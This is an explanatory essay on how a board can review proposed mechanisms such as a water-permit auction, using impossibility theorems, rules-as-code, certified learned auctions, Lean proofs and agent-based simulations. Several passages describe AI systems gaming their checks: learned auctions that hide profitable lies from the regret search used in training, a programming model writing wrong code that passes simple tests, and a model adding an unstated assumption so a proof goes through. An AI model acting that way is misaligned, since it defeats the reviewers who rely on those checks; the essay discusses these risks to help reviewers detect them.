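| Total | 3 | Total | 1 |

Farm A's rebate depends only on the values of B and C. Each combination of those two values appears once on the left and once on the right, so A's four rebates on the left add up to the same amount as its four on the right. The same is true of B's and C's rebates. All the rebates together must therefore have the same total on both sides, but they would need to total 3 on the left and 1 on the right.

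The vendor's permit auction returns all the money and is efficient if everyone bids honestly, so for some permit values, at least one farm can gain by bidding dishonestly.

The authority's own draft requires the same impossible combination. This is a serious error when the designer seeks approval, because only a mistaken or misleading proposal can seem to meet every requirement. The board should therefore screen its own specification first and decide what to give up.

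| Give up | Possible rule | Result with values of 10, 8 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Returning all the money to the farms | Second-price auction; each farm's rebate is a third of the lower of the other two bids | A wins and pays 8; the farms get 6 back |
| Efficiency | A random farm sits out and receives the payment from a second-price auction between the other two | All the money goes back, but A wins only two times in three |
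| Truthfulness | The vendor's equal split | All the money goes back, but the bids may not reveal who values the permit most |

The board may give up very little under the first option. It wanted to keep the money in the district, and it could still do that by spending the remaining 2 on the town's pipes, provided the farms don't benefit from the repairs. The farms' share can fall as low as a third of the payment, when the lowest bid is 0, so the draft's threshold should change from 100 percent to a third.

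Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, recommends treating impossibility results about AI systems as design rules, each with a computable boundary, a measured loss from crossing it and a remedy. The same approach works for the auction, where staying truthful and efficient costs the 2 that can't go back to the farms.

A different theorem would apply if Farm B already owned the permit and Farm A wanted to buy it. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a sale between one seller and one buyer whose private values could fall anywhere in two overlapping ranges. They proved that no trading rule can guarantee every worthwhile sale, leave both sides willing to take part and avoid an outside subsidy, even if honesty only has to be each side's best strategy on average. For example, a fixed price of 6 needs no subsidy and gives nobody a reason to lie, but it prevents a sale when the permit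 is worth 3 to the seller and 5 to the buyer. A vendor who claims to have solved this problem may have assumed that the ranges don't overlap and the buyer always values the permit more. A fixed price between the ranges would then work, and the reviewer can check whether the assumption fits the farms.

For voting rules, the screen is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If a rule can produce three or more outcomes, doesn't use chance, and lets voters rank the outcomes in any order, then either one voter always gets their way or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking. A vendor can avoid this result by assuming that voters have only certain kinds of preferences. For example, if every board member has an ideal water fee and likes other fees less the further they are from it, no member can gain by misreporting their ideal fee when the rule chooses the median. The vendor then has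 to show that board members do think about fees this way.

### Turning written rules into code

These theorems are little help with an ordinance, but drafters can make parts of a written rule exact by writing them as a program. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes a programming language for this purpose, aimed at tax and benefit law. A lawyer and a programmer go through the statute together, writing the code for each paragraph next to its text.

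Section 121 of the US tax code exempts some of the profit from selling a home. The pair starts with definitions, listing the facts that the section relies on but doesn't list in one place, such as when each spouse owned the home and lived in it. They then write the general rule, which exempts up to $250,000, and the exceptions, such as a $500,000 limit for some married couples. The program applies an exception if exactly one fits the case, and the general rule if no exception fits. If two exceptions fit, it reports a conflict. If neither an exception nor the general rule fits, it reports a gap. Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, interpret a conflict as an ambiguity that somebody has to resolve and a gap as a hole in the statute.

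The purpose of a benefit has to be written down separately, because a program that calculates the benefit doesn't contain the reason for paying it. Drafters can sometimes express a purpose as a property that must hold for every household, such as "earning one more euro never leaves anyone poorer", and have software search for a counterexample. *Étude formelle de l'implémentation du code des impôts* presents a prototype that encodes the French income tax for an automatic solver, built with general properties like this one in mind.

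Writing a law as code can also expose errors in the law and in existing software. The Catala team's program for French family benefits covers 27 articles of law and various orders in about 1,500 lines, including the legal text. When the team compared it with the code behind a state-sponsored simulator, they found that the simulator omitted an exemption from an income cap for single-child families in overseas territories. Housing benefits took 7,000 lines of code for 106 pages of law, and roughly two months of one person's work. Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani report that the team found a published order that gave €459 instead of €59.47, and another that lacked a table of parameters. The government corrected both.

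Catala has not yet replaced the official systems. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) lists two proofs of concept, one with the family benefits fund and one with the tax administration. The tax administration has gone further in adopting a related tool that runs its existing income tax code. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* reports that the developers validated this tool against the administration's private tests and that the administration began moving its production system to it.

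### What the code leaves out

A programmer who turns a law into code has to settle questions that the law leaves open, and may not notice doing so. Section 121 gives some surviving spouses the $500,000 limit if they sell within two years of the death. If the death was on February 29, 2004, one widely used software library puts the deadline at February 28, 2006, and another puts it at March 1 (Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux 2024, *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law*). For a widow who sells on March 1, the choice of library could decide whether another $250,000 is exempt. Monat and colleagues wrote a tool that flags calculations like this, and it found several in the housing benefits code.

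Other choices affect what people must disclose. The benefits fund's form asks for a child's date of conception, which is medical information, probably because this made the calculation easier to program. *Rules, Computation and Politics*, a study of the same housing benefits, sorts such unnoticed choices into imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization".

Some rules have no settled meaning to encode. A program could include a yes-or-no input for whether Kingsland's city manager had waived the cooling requirement, but it couldn't determine when a waiver would be reasonable. *Catala*, an assessment by the legal research project COHUBICOL, adds that the people writing the code usually have no authority to decide what the law means. If a court later changes the interpretation, somebody has to update the code.

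AI systems can do much of the translation, but a program that runs may still misstate the law. Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025), in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, tested models on French provisions that people had already encoded. With a few examples to imitate, GPT-4.1 wrote valid Catala syntax 88.8 percent of the time. Heydari and Leowald cite this figure as evidence that the approach is feasible, and newer models would presumably do better. But in one of the study's samples, another model had a housing rule expire at the end of December 2023 instead of the start of October. Catala might report a conflict if the code also contained a replacement rule that began in October, but it would not warn about a wrong amount in euros.

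People miss these errors too. The Catala team gave 18 French law students a short introduction and a program for part of Section 121, in which the team had reversed a "less than or equal to" sign. Seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law, but only two of those seven had spotted the error. The team found this encouraging after a two-hour session with students who had never programmed and didn't know US tax law. But an authority that relied on their certification would usually have approved the wrong rule. The authority would do better to have lawyers work out the correct results for a set of cases by hand before they see the code, and then run the program on those cases.

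### How specifications fail

The most dangerous omission is a harm that nobody listed. A designer that optimizes for the listed requirements has no reason to protect anything else, and may sacrifice it for a better score. The authority's draft protects the amount of water that reaches the town but not its quality, so the proposal still passes if the winning farm plants a crop that needs more pesticide. Kingsland's council might not have thought to list the submarine base whose commander later stepped in. Publishing the list of affected groups and asking who is missing would catch some of these omissions with little effort.

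A proposal can also meet a threshold without achieving the threshold's purpose. Suppose the authority required average regret below 0.2 across 100 test cases. An auction could pass with an average of 0.1 even if, in one of those cases, a farm could gain 10 by lying, which is as much as the permit is worth to Farm A. The auction would fail a limit on its worst case. Similarly, if no owner may hold more than half of the district's permits, a farmer can get around the limit by registering some of them to a relative's company, so the definition of "owner" matters as much as the number.

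Reviewers may also disagree about what the rules are for, and better measurement won't settle that. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, list three common objectives. The utilitarian objective is the sum of everyone's gains, the egalitarian objective is the smallest individual gain, and the Nash objective is the $n$th root of the product of the gains for $n$ people. In this example, a different rule scores highest on each objective.

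| Rule | Gains of A, B and C | Total | Nash | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8, 1, 1 | **10** | 2.0 | 1 |
| Y | 4, 3, 2 | 9 | **2.9** | 2 |
| Z | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | **2.5** |

Zhang and colleagues propose that participants vote on the objective before an AI designer optimizes for it, and vote again each round. In their demonstration, players pick apples, a planner taxes and redistributes the harvest, and the players vote for either productivity or equality. A majority vote between two options gives nobody a reason to lie, but with three the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies, and voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose each farm votes for the objective that pays it best, so that every objective gets one vote. If the highest-total objective wins ties, rule X is chosen and Farm C gains 1. Farm C could gain 2 by voting instead for the Nash objective,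 which is Farm B's choice. Zhang and colleagues leave open how far a better voting method could reduce this problem.

The board could also choose the objective itself. In either case, it should record who disagreed and require vendors to report all three numbers, so that those who were overruled can see how much they lost by the decision.

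## Proving that a mechanism has the properties claimed for it

The vendor's permit auction returns every dollar to the farms, so Green and Laffont's theorem implies that some farm can sometimes gain by lying about its value. For example, suppose Farm B values the permit at 8 but bids 9.9. Farm A still wins with its bid of 10, but it now pays 9.9, and every farm's rebate rises from 2.67 to 3.30. Farm B gains 0.63. As its bid approaches 10, its gain approaches 0.67, which is its regret. Farm C can gain just as much by doing the same. The money comes from Farm A, whose net gain falls from 4.67 to 3.40 when Farm B bids 9.9.

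This is risky for Farm B, which doesn't know that Farm A will bid 10. If Farm B bids 10.5, it wins, pays 10 and ends up with 1.33, half of what it would have earned by bidding honestly, and the permit goes to the wrong farm. The auction therefore rewards farms that guess well. In Boston, some parents similarly gamed the school assignment system by misreporting their preferences, while others did not. The city replaced it with a truthful system on grounds of fairness, according to *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (Curry, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020).

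One profitable lie is enough to show that the auction isn't truthful, but showing that an auction is truthful takes a proof.

### Repairing the permit auction

A farm can cheat because its bid can raise its own rebate. The board can fix this by giving up full repayment and paying each farm a third of the lower of the other two bids. The computer scientist Ruggiero Cavallo proposed rebates of this kind in 2006.

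| Farm | Bid | Pays | Other two bids | Rebate | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 8 and 5 | 5/3 = 1.67 | 3.67 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 10 and 5 | 5/3 = 1.67 | 1.67 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 10 and 8 | 8/3 = 2.67 | 2.67 |

The proof of truthfulness takes two lines. Let $g_i$ be farm $i$'s gain in an ordinary second-price auction and $r_i$ its rebate:

$$u_i(b_i, b_{-i}) = g_i(b_i, b_{-i}) + r_i(b_{-i})$$

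An honest bid makes $g_i$ as large as possible, as in any second-price auction. The farm's own bid $b_i$ doesn't appear in $r_i$, so the farm can't change its rebate by lying.

Two other requirements are just as quick to prove. Neither term is negative for an honest farm, so no honest farm loses by taking part. Removing one bid can't raise the second-highest bid, so each rebate is at most a third of the payment, and the authority therefore never pays out more than it collects.

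Farm B may complain that Farm C bid less and got a bigger rebate. But bidding 4 would not have changed Farm B's rebate, which is a third of Farm C's bid of 5. The proof covers only one farm changing its bid, so whoever later tests the rules for weaknesses will have to consider farms that coordinate.

### Auctions that a neural network has learned

Economists mostly have no formula for the best way to sell several items to several bidders, so researchers have trained neural networks to find good rules. The best-known system is RegretNet, which Paul Dütting and colleagues introduced in 2019. The network takes in all the bids, and it outputs each bidder's chance of winning each item and what each bidder pays. Its structure ensures that it never hands out more than one of each item and never charges honest bidders more than their expected winnings are worth to them. Truthfulness, however, is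 only something that training encourages. As Curry and colleagues describe it, training minimizes

$$-\sum_i p_i + \sum_i \lambda_i \hat{r}_i + \frac{\rho}{2}\Big(\sum_i \hat{r}_i\Big)^2$$

over many sampled sets of bidders' values. Here $p_i$ is what bidder $i$ pays and $\hat{r}_i$ is an estimate of its regret. The first term rewards revenue and the other two penalize regret. The weights $\lambda_i$ and $\rho$ increase during training, which makes any remaining regret more and more expensive.

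The estimate $\hat{r}_i$ is the weak point. Regret is the gain from the best possible lie, and the training program looks for that lie by gradient ascent. It starts from some bid, calculates which small change would help the bidder most, makes that change and repeats.

The vendor's original permit auction shows how the search can miss a profitable lie. Suppose the other farms bid 10 and 5, and the program is looking for Farm B's best lie. Between 5 and 10, each extra dollar Farm B bids raises its rebate by a third of a dollar. Below 5 and above 10, small changes to the bid make no difference. A search that starts at 3 or 12 therefore has no slope to follow and stops without finding a profitable lie. A search that starts at 8 and takes 25 steps of 0.01 moves in the right direction but stops at 8.25 and reports a gain of 0.08, when the true regret is 0.67.

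A search for profitable lies gives only a lower bound on a bidder's regret. The bidder could really get any gain the search finds, but the search may have missed a better lie. A vendor who reports "regret of 0.001" from such a search has shown only that regret is at least 0.001.

The difference can be large. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) measured the regret of three learned auctions for three bidders and ten items, testing each with the search settings its own developers used and with those used for the other two.

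| Search settings | RegretNet's regret (thousandths) | ALGnet's regret | RegretFormer's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet's | 1.62 | 4.78 | 10.59 |
| ALGnet's | 0.40 | 1.56 | 144.02 |
| RegretFormer's | 1.55 | 3.89 | 5.17 |

RegretFormer's regret was 28 times as high when measured with ALGnet's settings as with its own. RegretFormer's settings used one starting point, while ALGnet's used 300 and much smaller steps. But more computing doesn't always help. RegretNet's settings used 1,000 starting points and far more steps than ALGnet's, yet missed most of RegretFormer's regret.

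Thorough searches can also be slow. For an ALGnet auction with five bidders and ten items, a three-hour search gave a regret estimate of 0.00015. After 216.9 hours, the estimate had leveled off at 0.00524, about 35 times as high.

You et al. propose looking first for the best lie about each item separately. With 1,000 possible bids per item and ten items, this means checking 10,000 bids for each bidder instead of $10^{30}$ combinations. The largest gain from any of these lies is a lower bound on the bidder's regret, so a reviewer can reject a vendor's reported regret if it falls below that bound. The single-item lies are also good starting points for a full search, which then takes hours instead of days.

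A reviewer should be especially careful with a search for profitable lies that the designer also used in training. Training penalizes only the lies the search finds, so it can lower the penalty either by making lies unprofitable or by making profitable lies harder for that search to find. Similarly, Wen and colleagues' programming model learned to write wrong programs that passed the students' simple tests. The reviewer should run a different search and keep its settings secret from the vendor.

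### Three stronger guarantees

Curry and colleagues replaced the search with an exact calculation. Many neural networks consist of units that output zero when their input is negative (off) and otherwise pass it on unchanged (on). Once we know which units are on, the network is a linear function. Each unit's state can therefore be written as a variable that is 0 or 1. An integer-programming solver can then find the bid that gains the most across all combinations of states, ruling out large groups of them at once. RegretNet contains smooth functions that don't fit this format, so the researchers replaced them with similar ones made of straight pieces.

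With two bidders and two items, each worth between 0 and 1 to each bidder, the average true regret was between 0.011 and 0.017. Gradient ascent had typically found only 60 to 80 percent of it. In a few cases the regret was about 0.1, in an auction where a bidder could gain at most 2. The solver took a few seconds to a few minutes per case, and adding items slowed it considerably.

Each certificate covers one bidder with one set of true values, facing one set of rival bids. The researchers checked 1,000 random cases in the main experiments. A reviewer who does the same knows the exact regret in those cases and has good evidence about the average regret, but regret could still be high in a case that wasn't checked.

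*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) builds an auction that is truthful for every possible set of values. Each bidder faces a menu of bundles with prices, which may depend on the other bidders' bids but not on the bidder's own. The auction then gives each bidder the option that is best for it according to its bid. Lying doesn't change a bidder's menu, so it can't get the bidder a better option than bidding truthfully would.

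In the repaired permit auction, when the other farms bid 8 and 5, Farm A effectively chooses between getting the permit for 6.33 (the price of 8 minus the rebate of 1.67) and receiving 1.67 without the permit. Farm A's bid can't change either offer. In the vendor's original version, Farm B's offer without the permit was a third of its own bid whenever that bid was the second-highest. Every truthful auction can be written as a menu of offers for each bidder that doesn't depend on that bidder's own bid, so a board can ask the vendor for the menus and check whether any farm's own bid appears in its menu.

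When there are several bidders, two of them may choose the same item. Scaling back both allocations would break the guarantee, because each bidder's offer would then depend on its own bid through the other's choice. GemNet's training penalizes such clashes, which makes them rare. After training, a solver adjusts the prices at a grid of possible values until no clash remains at any grid point, with a safety margin at each. The researchers limit how fast the network's output can change and prove that the margin is then large enough to prevent clashes between the grid points as well.

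For two bidders and two items, the basic version of this adjustment would have required solving 10,000 optimization problems at an average of 9,771 seconds each, or about three years in total. Wang and colleagues skipped menus that already worked and options that no bidder would choose, which reduced this to 3,527 problems of about one second each, or roughly an hour. The number of problems still grows exponentially with the number of bidders and items. *MenuNet* (2026) extends the menu approach to matching markets, such as school assignment, including markets with flexible quotas.

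The third approach is for learned auctions that aren't perfectly truthful, and it limits how often their regret is high. Lotan, Talgam-Cohen and Romano (2024), in *Conformalized Strategy-Proof Auctions*, train a second network to predict an auction's regret from the bids. They compare its predictions with the actual regret in thousands of other auctions and work out a correction that would have been large enough in 99 percent of them. When new bids arrive, the auction goes ahead only if the predicted regret plus this correction is below a set limit.

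With two bidders and three items, RegretNet's worst regret in 10,000 test auctions was 0.164. With a limit of 0.035, the rule accepted 94.4 percent of the auctions, and the worst regret among them was 0.032. Average revenue fell only from 1.41 to 1.38.

The guarantee is that at most 1 percent of all auctions will both pass the rule and exceed the limit. If the rule accepted only 5 percent of auctions, up to a fifth of those accepted could exceed the limit. The guarantee also requires new auctions to resemble the earlier ones, and they may not once bidders start exploiting the rule. The method also requires measuring the actual regret in the earlier auctions, which a weak search would understate. Because the decision to go ahead depends on the bids, a bidder that expects to do badly might be able to get the auction canceled. A water authority that sells one permit a year wouldn't have enough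 past auctions to use this method.

| Method | What it establishes | Largest test | Revenue, two bidders and two items | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry and colleagues | Exact regret in each case checked | 3 bidders, 3 items | 0.87–0.88 | Seconds to minutes per case |
| Wang and colleagues | Zero regret in every case | 2 bidders, 10 items; 8 bidders, 2 items | 0.88 | About an hour to adjust prices with two bidders and two items |
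| Lotan and colleagues | At most a 1% chance of accepting an auction over the limit | 3 bidders, 5 items | 0.92 | Thousands of earlier auctions; rejects 6–11% of new ones |

The revenue column makes the methods that leave some regret look better than they are, because the researchers calculate revenue as if everyone bid honestly. In *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*, Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026) calculate a ceiling on the revenue that any truthful auction could earn. RegretNet's reported revenue can exceed this ceiling. GemNet's revenue is within 1.8 percent of it for two bidders and two items, and within 3.7 percent for three bidders and two items. If a vendor claims that an auction is truthful and earns more than such a ceiling, a board can conclude that at least one of the claims is false.

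A neural network also finds the ceiling. Its structure ensures that every answer is a valid ceiling for an auction with a finite list of possible values, so poor training can only make the ceiling higher than necessary. Jiang and colleagues prove that they can extend the ceiling to continuous values if every value in a range is equally likely. For other distributions, they prove only that the result approaches a valid ceiling as the list of values gets finer.

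### Proofs that a computer checks

The proof for the permit auction is short enough for a board member to follow. When a proof runs to 50 pages, the board can ask for a version that a proof checker accepts, which is a program that confirms that each step follows from the stated assumptions. This check is mechanical even if finding the proof took great ingenuity.

In *Computer-aided Verification in Mechanism Design* (2015), Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues apply this idea to auctions. They write the auction as a program and imagine running it twice with the same rival bids. In the first run a bidder bids their true value, and in the second they make an arbitrary bid. The researchers then add a statement that the bidder gains at least as much in the first run as in the second, along with notes about what each part of the program does. The software generates the conditions that must be proved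 and passes them to automatic solvers.

The solvers verified the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism without further help. This mechanism generalizes the second-price auction to many items by charging each participant the loss that its presence causes the others. The researchers also verified a more complicated method that turns almost any procedure for choosing an outcome into one where honesty is each participant's best strategy on average. The solvers proved all but one step of this second result, and the researchers proved the remaining step with a more manual tool.

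AI systems can now do most of the work of proving a mechanism's properties. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a library of economics and computer science papers that language models have translated into Lean, a widely used proof checker. By July 2026 the library contained 20 complete papers and 4 partial ones, with 986,391 lines of code, none of which Garg wrote by hand. One paper on search engines' ad auctions took 133,338 lines. The first 13 papers and about 5 still in progress used tokens worth $16,416 at list prices, or roughly $1,000 per paper, which would be a small expense for a government about to adopt a national auction.

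The translations revealed some mistakes in the original papers, but none was fatal. One printed bound seemed to be missing a factor of 2, and one strict inequality needed an unstated assumption.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the Lean file, but not that this statement means the same as the one in the paper. Garg found that most errors came from translating statements into Lean. For example, a model might list as an assumption something it was supposed to prove. Lean then accepts the proof because the conclusion follows from the assumption.

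Garg's main safeguard is to have one model translate the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the paper, and have another compare the translation with the original. Garg notes that these models may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the code. When Garg wrote, people had reviewed only 10 of the 27 statements in one paper and none in the other 23 papers. Garg could not tell whether the library's definition of one standard algorithm is correct.

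This is less of a problem for a single auction than for a library of 24 papers. The board needs someone who reads Lean to check the definitions of the auction and of truthfulness, and the final theorem. These might fit on two pages, and nobody has to read the other 100,000 lines.

### Searching for the worst case

When no rule can have every property a board wants, it is useful to know how badly a given rule can perform. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem shows that sales between one buyer and one seller are such a case. One simple rule for these sales, the Random Offerer mechanism, flips a coin to decide whether the buyer or the seller names a take-it-or-leave-it price. Economists had conjectured that this rule always captures at least half of the possible gains from trade on average. Researchers later found counterexamples, including one in which the possible gains were about 2.02 times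 what the rule captured.

Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A New Lower Bound for the Random Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade*, used Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system to look for a worse case. They kept the buyer's distribution of values from the earlier counterexample and had a language model repeatedly rewrite a short program that generates the seller's distribution. Each version's score was the ratio of possible to captured gains. The search produced an odd formula containing a sine wave, which raised the ratio to 2.0749, so the rule captures only about 48 percent of the possible gains in that case. A further search over the buyer's distribution raised the ratio to 2.08.

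Differences this small could easily come from rounding errors, so Cai and colleagues rounded the probabilities first and then calculated the ratio exactly with whole numbers. Anyone can repeat the calculation, so nobody has to trust the AI system that found the example. The true worst case could still be worse than this example, because earlier proofs guarantee only that the rule captures at least 1/3.15 of the possible gains, or about 32 percent.

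A board could ask a second AI system to run this kind of search on a vendor's proposal. For the repaired permit auction, the search should soon find the worst case for the farms' share, a lowest bid of 0. If the search finds nothing bad in a more complicated auction, that is some reassurance but not proof, as with a failed search for profitable lies.

### Can bidders tell that honesty is best?

A farm that doesn't understand or believe the proof may still lie. In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard called obvious strategy-proofness. It requires that, at any point where a participant could first depart from the honest strategy, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing.

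A sealed-bid second-price auction fails this test. If Farm B bids its true value of 8, its worst outcome is to lose and gain nothing. If it bids 9, its best outcome is that the others bid 0 and it gets a permit worth 8 for free. Bidding 8 would also have won the permit for free in that case, but Farm B has to compare the two bids case by case to see this.

An ascending auction passes this test. The price rises until only one farm is left, and that farm pays the price at which the last rival quit. When the price is 6, Farm B gets nothing if it quits, and it can't do worse than that by staying in until the price reaches 8. Once the price goes above 8, it can't gain by staying, so Farm B can decide when to quit without thinking about the other farms. In Li's experiments, people played the honest strategy more often in ascending auctions than in sealed-bid ones.

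Cavallo's rebates make the ascending version harder to understand. Suppose all three farms are still in at a price of 6. If Farm B stays, Farm C might quit immediately and Farm A might outlast Farm B, which would leave Farm B with a rebate of 2. If Farm B quits now, the others might both continue to 9, which would give it a rebate of 3. Bidding honestly is still best, because Farm B's choice doesn't affect when truthful rivals quit, but this is no longer obvious. Once one farm has quit, the rebates of the other two are settled and the choice becomes obvious again. A board that worries about confusing bidders might prefer to drop the rebates and spend all the money on the town.

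Barthe and colleagues note that Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal, two economists who worked on the US government's auction for reallocating radio spectrum, argued that the auction should be obviously strategy-proof. Barthe and colleagues worry that this standard rules out many useful auctions, and suggest giving participants a proof that they can run through a checker themselves. This would help a telecommunications company with its own engineers. A farmer would probably have to trust someone else's explanation of what the theorem means, so a simpler rule seems better for the permit auction.

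### True theorems that mislead

A proof checker is especially useful when the designer is seeking approval, because it accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it, and submitting 1,000 attempts doesn't help the designer unless one of them is valid. But a designer can still get a bad rule approved by proving a theorem that doesn't mean what the board thinks it means.

The theorem may not apply to the situation in which the mechanism will be used. The argument for second-price auctions assumes that a losing farm doesn't care who wins. Suppose the permit is worth 10 to Farm A and 8 to Farm B, but they sell the same crop, and Farm B will lose 3 in sales if Farm A gets the permit. If Farm B wins at a price of 10, it loses only 2 overall. Its best bid is now 11, and it takes the permit from a farm that values the water more. The vendor's theorem is still correct for farms that don't compete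 with each other.

A definition can also contain an assumption that the board would reject if it noticed it. Suppose the vendor resubmits its original auction with a theorem that no farm gains by misreporting, and the Lean file defines a bid as a number between 0 and the farm's true value. Every profitable lie in the original auction is a bid above the farm's true value, so this definition excludes them all. The theorem is therefore true, and Lean will accept the proof. The board could miss the restriction because it looks reasonable, since a farm shouldn't want to pay more than the permit is worth. The restriction could also be added without any intent to deceive, for example by a model that failed to prove the full theorem and found that the proof works with the restriction.

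The theorem may also leave out what matters most. A rule that gives the permit to Farm C for free, whatever anyone bids, is truthful, never runs a deficit, and leaves no farm worse off for taking part. A board that asked only for those three properties would have to accept it. A less obvious proposal might attach the repaired auction to a clause that lets only large farms bid, and the proof would not cover that clause.

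The board can protect itself by having its own economist write the formal statement before any proposal arrives, so that the vendor supplies only the proof. The economist should then test the statement on rules whose properties are already known. A standard second-price auction should satisfy the definition of truthfulness, and the vendor's original auction should not. If the original auction does satisfy it, the definition of a bid is probably too narrow. The rule that always favors Farm C should fail the requirement that the permit go to the farm that values it most.

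This won't reveal that Farms A and B are competitors. To find that out, the board can list the theorem's assumptions in plain language and ask the farms about each one, including whether they care who else gets the permit.

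## Testing the proposal on simulated participants who adapt

A proof about a single auction doesn't cover what the farms learn from past results when the auction runs every year, and for a tax schedule there may be no useful theorem at all. A reviewer can study such cases with an agent-based test, in which a program applies the rules to simulated participants who each make their own decisions. For the water authority, the steps are:

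1. List the state variables, which are the facts the program tracks from year to year. These include each farm's value for the permit, past bids and prices, and the river's flow.
2. Choose the participants, such as the three farms and the town downstream.
3. Give each participant a decision rule. A farm might bid its true value, copy last year's winner, or search for the most profitable bid.
4. Add shocks, such as a drought or a fall in crop prices.
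5. Run the program many times with different random draws, and record the spread of results as well as the average.
6. Change the assumptions one at a time to see which ones the results depend on. This is sensitivity analysis.
7. Put the existing rule through the same program with the same draws. Many of the program's errors will affect both rules, so the difference between them is usually more reliable than either result alone.

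### The permit auction, run twice

In the first run, the program has every farm bid its true value, so every year's result matches the vendor's table. If the program draws other values at random, the permit still always goes to the farm that values it most. The vendor could accurately report that the auction passed every simulation, but the simulations assumed honest bidding, which the board needed to test.

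In the second run, the farms learn from each year's bids, which the authority publishes. Each farm works out what every other bid, in steps of 0.01, would have earned against the same rival bids, and switches if another bid would have earned more. Farm A stays at 10, and Farms B and C both switch to 9.99. The price rises from 8 to 9.99, each rebate rises from 2.67 to 3.33, and Farm A's net gain falls from 4.67 to 3.34. After that, no farm can gain by changing its bid.

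Suppose the authority currently gives the permit away by lottery. The table compares average gains.

| Rule | Farm A | Farm B | Farm C | Left for the town | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 3.33 | 2.67 | 1.67 | 0 | 7.67 |
| Vendor's auction, scripted honest bids | 4.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0 | 10 |
| Vendor's auction, learning farms | 3.34 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 0 | 10 |
| Repaired auction, learning farms | 3.67 | 1.67 | 2.67 | 2 | 10 |

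Once its rivals have learned, Farm A does no better under the vendor's auction than under the lottery. The repaired auction is truthful, so the bids stay at 10, 8 and 5. The table also shows the board that Farm B would prefer the lottery to the repaired auction.

A board that checked only who wins would still miss the problem with the vendor's version, because Farm A keeps winning. A shock such as a crop failure would reveal it. If the permit's value to Farm A falls to 9 for a year and Farm A bids 9, one of the other farms wins and pays 9.99. If the winner is Farm C, to which the permit is worth only 5, it loses 1.66 even after its rebate.

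The outcome depends on Farm A's first bid and on the number of farms. If Farm A had started by bidding 8.01, the price would have stayed at 8, because Farm B could push it higher only by risking a win it doesn't want. Any price from 8 to just under 10 can persist, so the board should treat Farm A's gain as a range from 3.34 to 4.67. Pushing the price from 8 to 10 raises each rebate by 0.67 with three farms but by only 0.07 with 30, so a vendor that tested only large auctions would barely notice the problem.

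### Why past behavior can mislead

Suppose the authority based its script of honest bids on ten years of ordinary second-price auctions in which farms did bid honestly. That finding still wouldn't apply to the vendor's auction. A losing farm gains nothing by raising the price in an ordinary auction, but it can gain in the vendor's auction because of the rebates.

This is an example of the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. Patterns in past data reflect the choices people made under the rules of the time. If a government changes the rules, people have reason to choose differently, and the patterns may disappear.

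A simulation can have this problem even if it uses detailed data. *Beyond Revenue and Welfare* (2025) estimates how Canada's auction of 3800 MHz radio licenses would have gone if companies could have received discounts for promising to build more of their networks. It keeps the calculation manageable by limiting each company to the bundles of licenses it bid for in the real auction. Some evidence supports this shortcut, since companies tend to settle on a few packages before bidding starts. But a discount for building networks could make a company want a rural license that it ignored under the old rules, and this simulation can't show that.

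The usual response to the Lucas critique is to give simulated participants goals instead of habits and let them work out new behavior under each rule.

### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), from Salesforce, is the best-known attempt to do this for taxes. It used two levels of reinforcement learning. Simulated workers at the lower level learned to earn the most after-tax income for the least labor. A planner at the upper level learned which tax rates led to the highest social welfare, given how the workers responded.

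Training the planner and the workers at once is unstable, because each change in the tax rates changes what the workers should do, and their new behavior changes which rates are best. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced labor costs and taxes gradually, and exposed the workers to many random tax rates before the planner began to optimize. Otherwise a high tax might have appeared harmless only because the workers hadn't yet learned to avoid it.

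The researchers first tried the system on a problem with a known answer. The economist Emmanuel Saez had derived a formula for the best tax rates based on the distribution of incomes and their elasticity, which is how strongly incomes respond when people keep a larger share of each extra dollar. In a simple economy that met the formula's assumptions, with 100 workers who each made one decision, the planner's rates nearly matched the formula's. A reviewer can ask for the same kind of test for any simulator.

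They then used a small game world in which four or ten workers gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses over ten tax years. The government divided the tax revenue equally among the workers. In one layout, the planner's rates beat the Saez formula by about 8 percent on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to poorer workers, and by about 12 percent on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten workers, the advantages were about 2 and 9 percent. The comparison was fair because the researchers tried many elasticities in the formula and used the one that gave the best results.

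The workers also learned to avoid taxes. The planner's highest rates applied to incomes between 39 and 160 coins, with lower rates on either side, so workers could reduce their tax by alternating high and low incomes. As a simplified example, suppose income between 40 and 160 coins is taxed at 50 percent and all other income is untaxed. A worker who earns 150 coins in each of two years pays 110 in total, while a worker who earns 260 one year and 40 the next has the same total income but pays only 60. Workers in the simulation discovered this kind of timing on their own. They didn't do it under a version of the US federal schedule, where rates rise with income and uneven earnings would have increased their tax. The planner's rates still performed better despite the avoidance.

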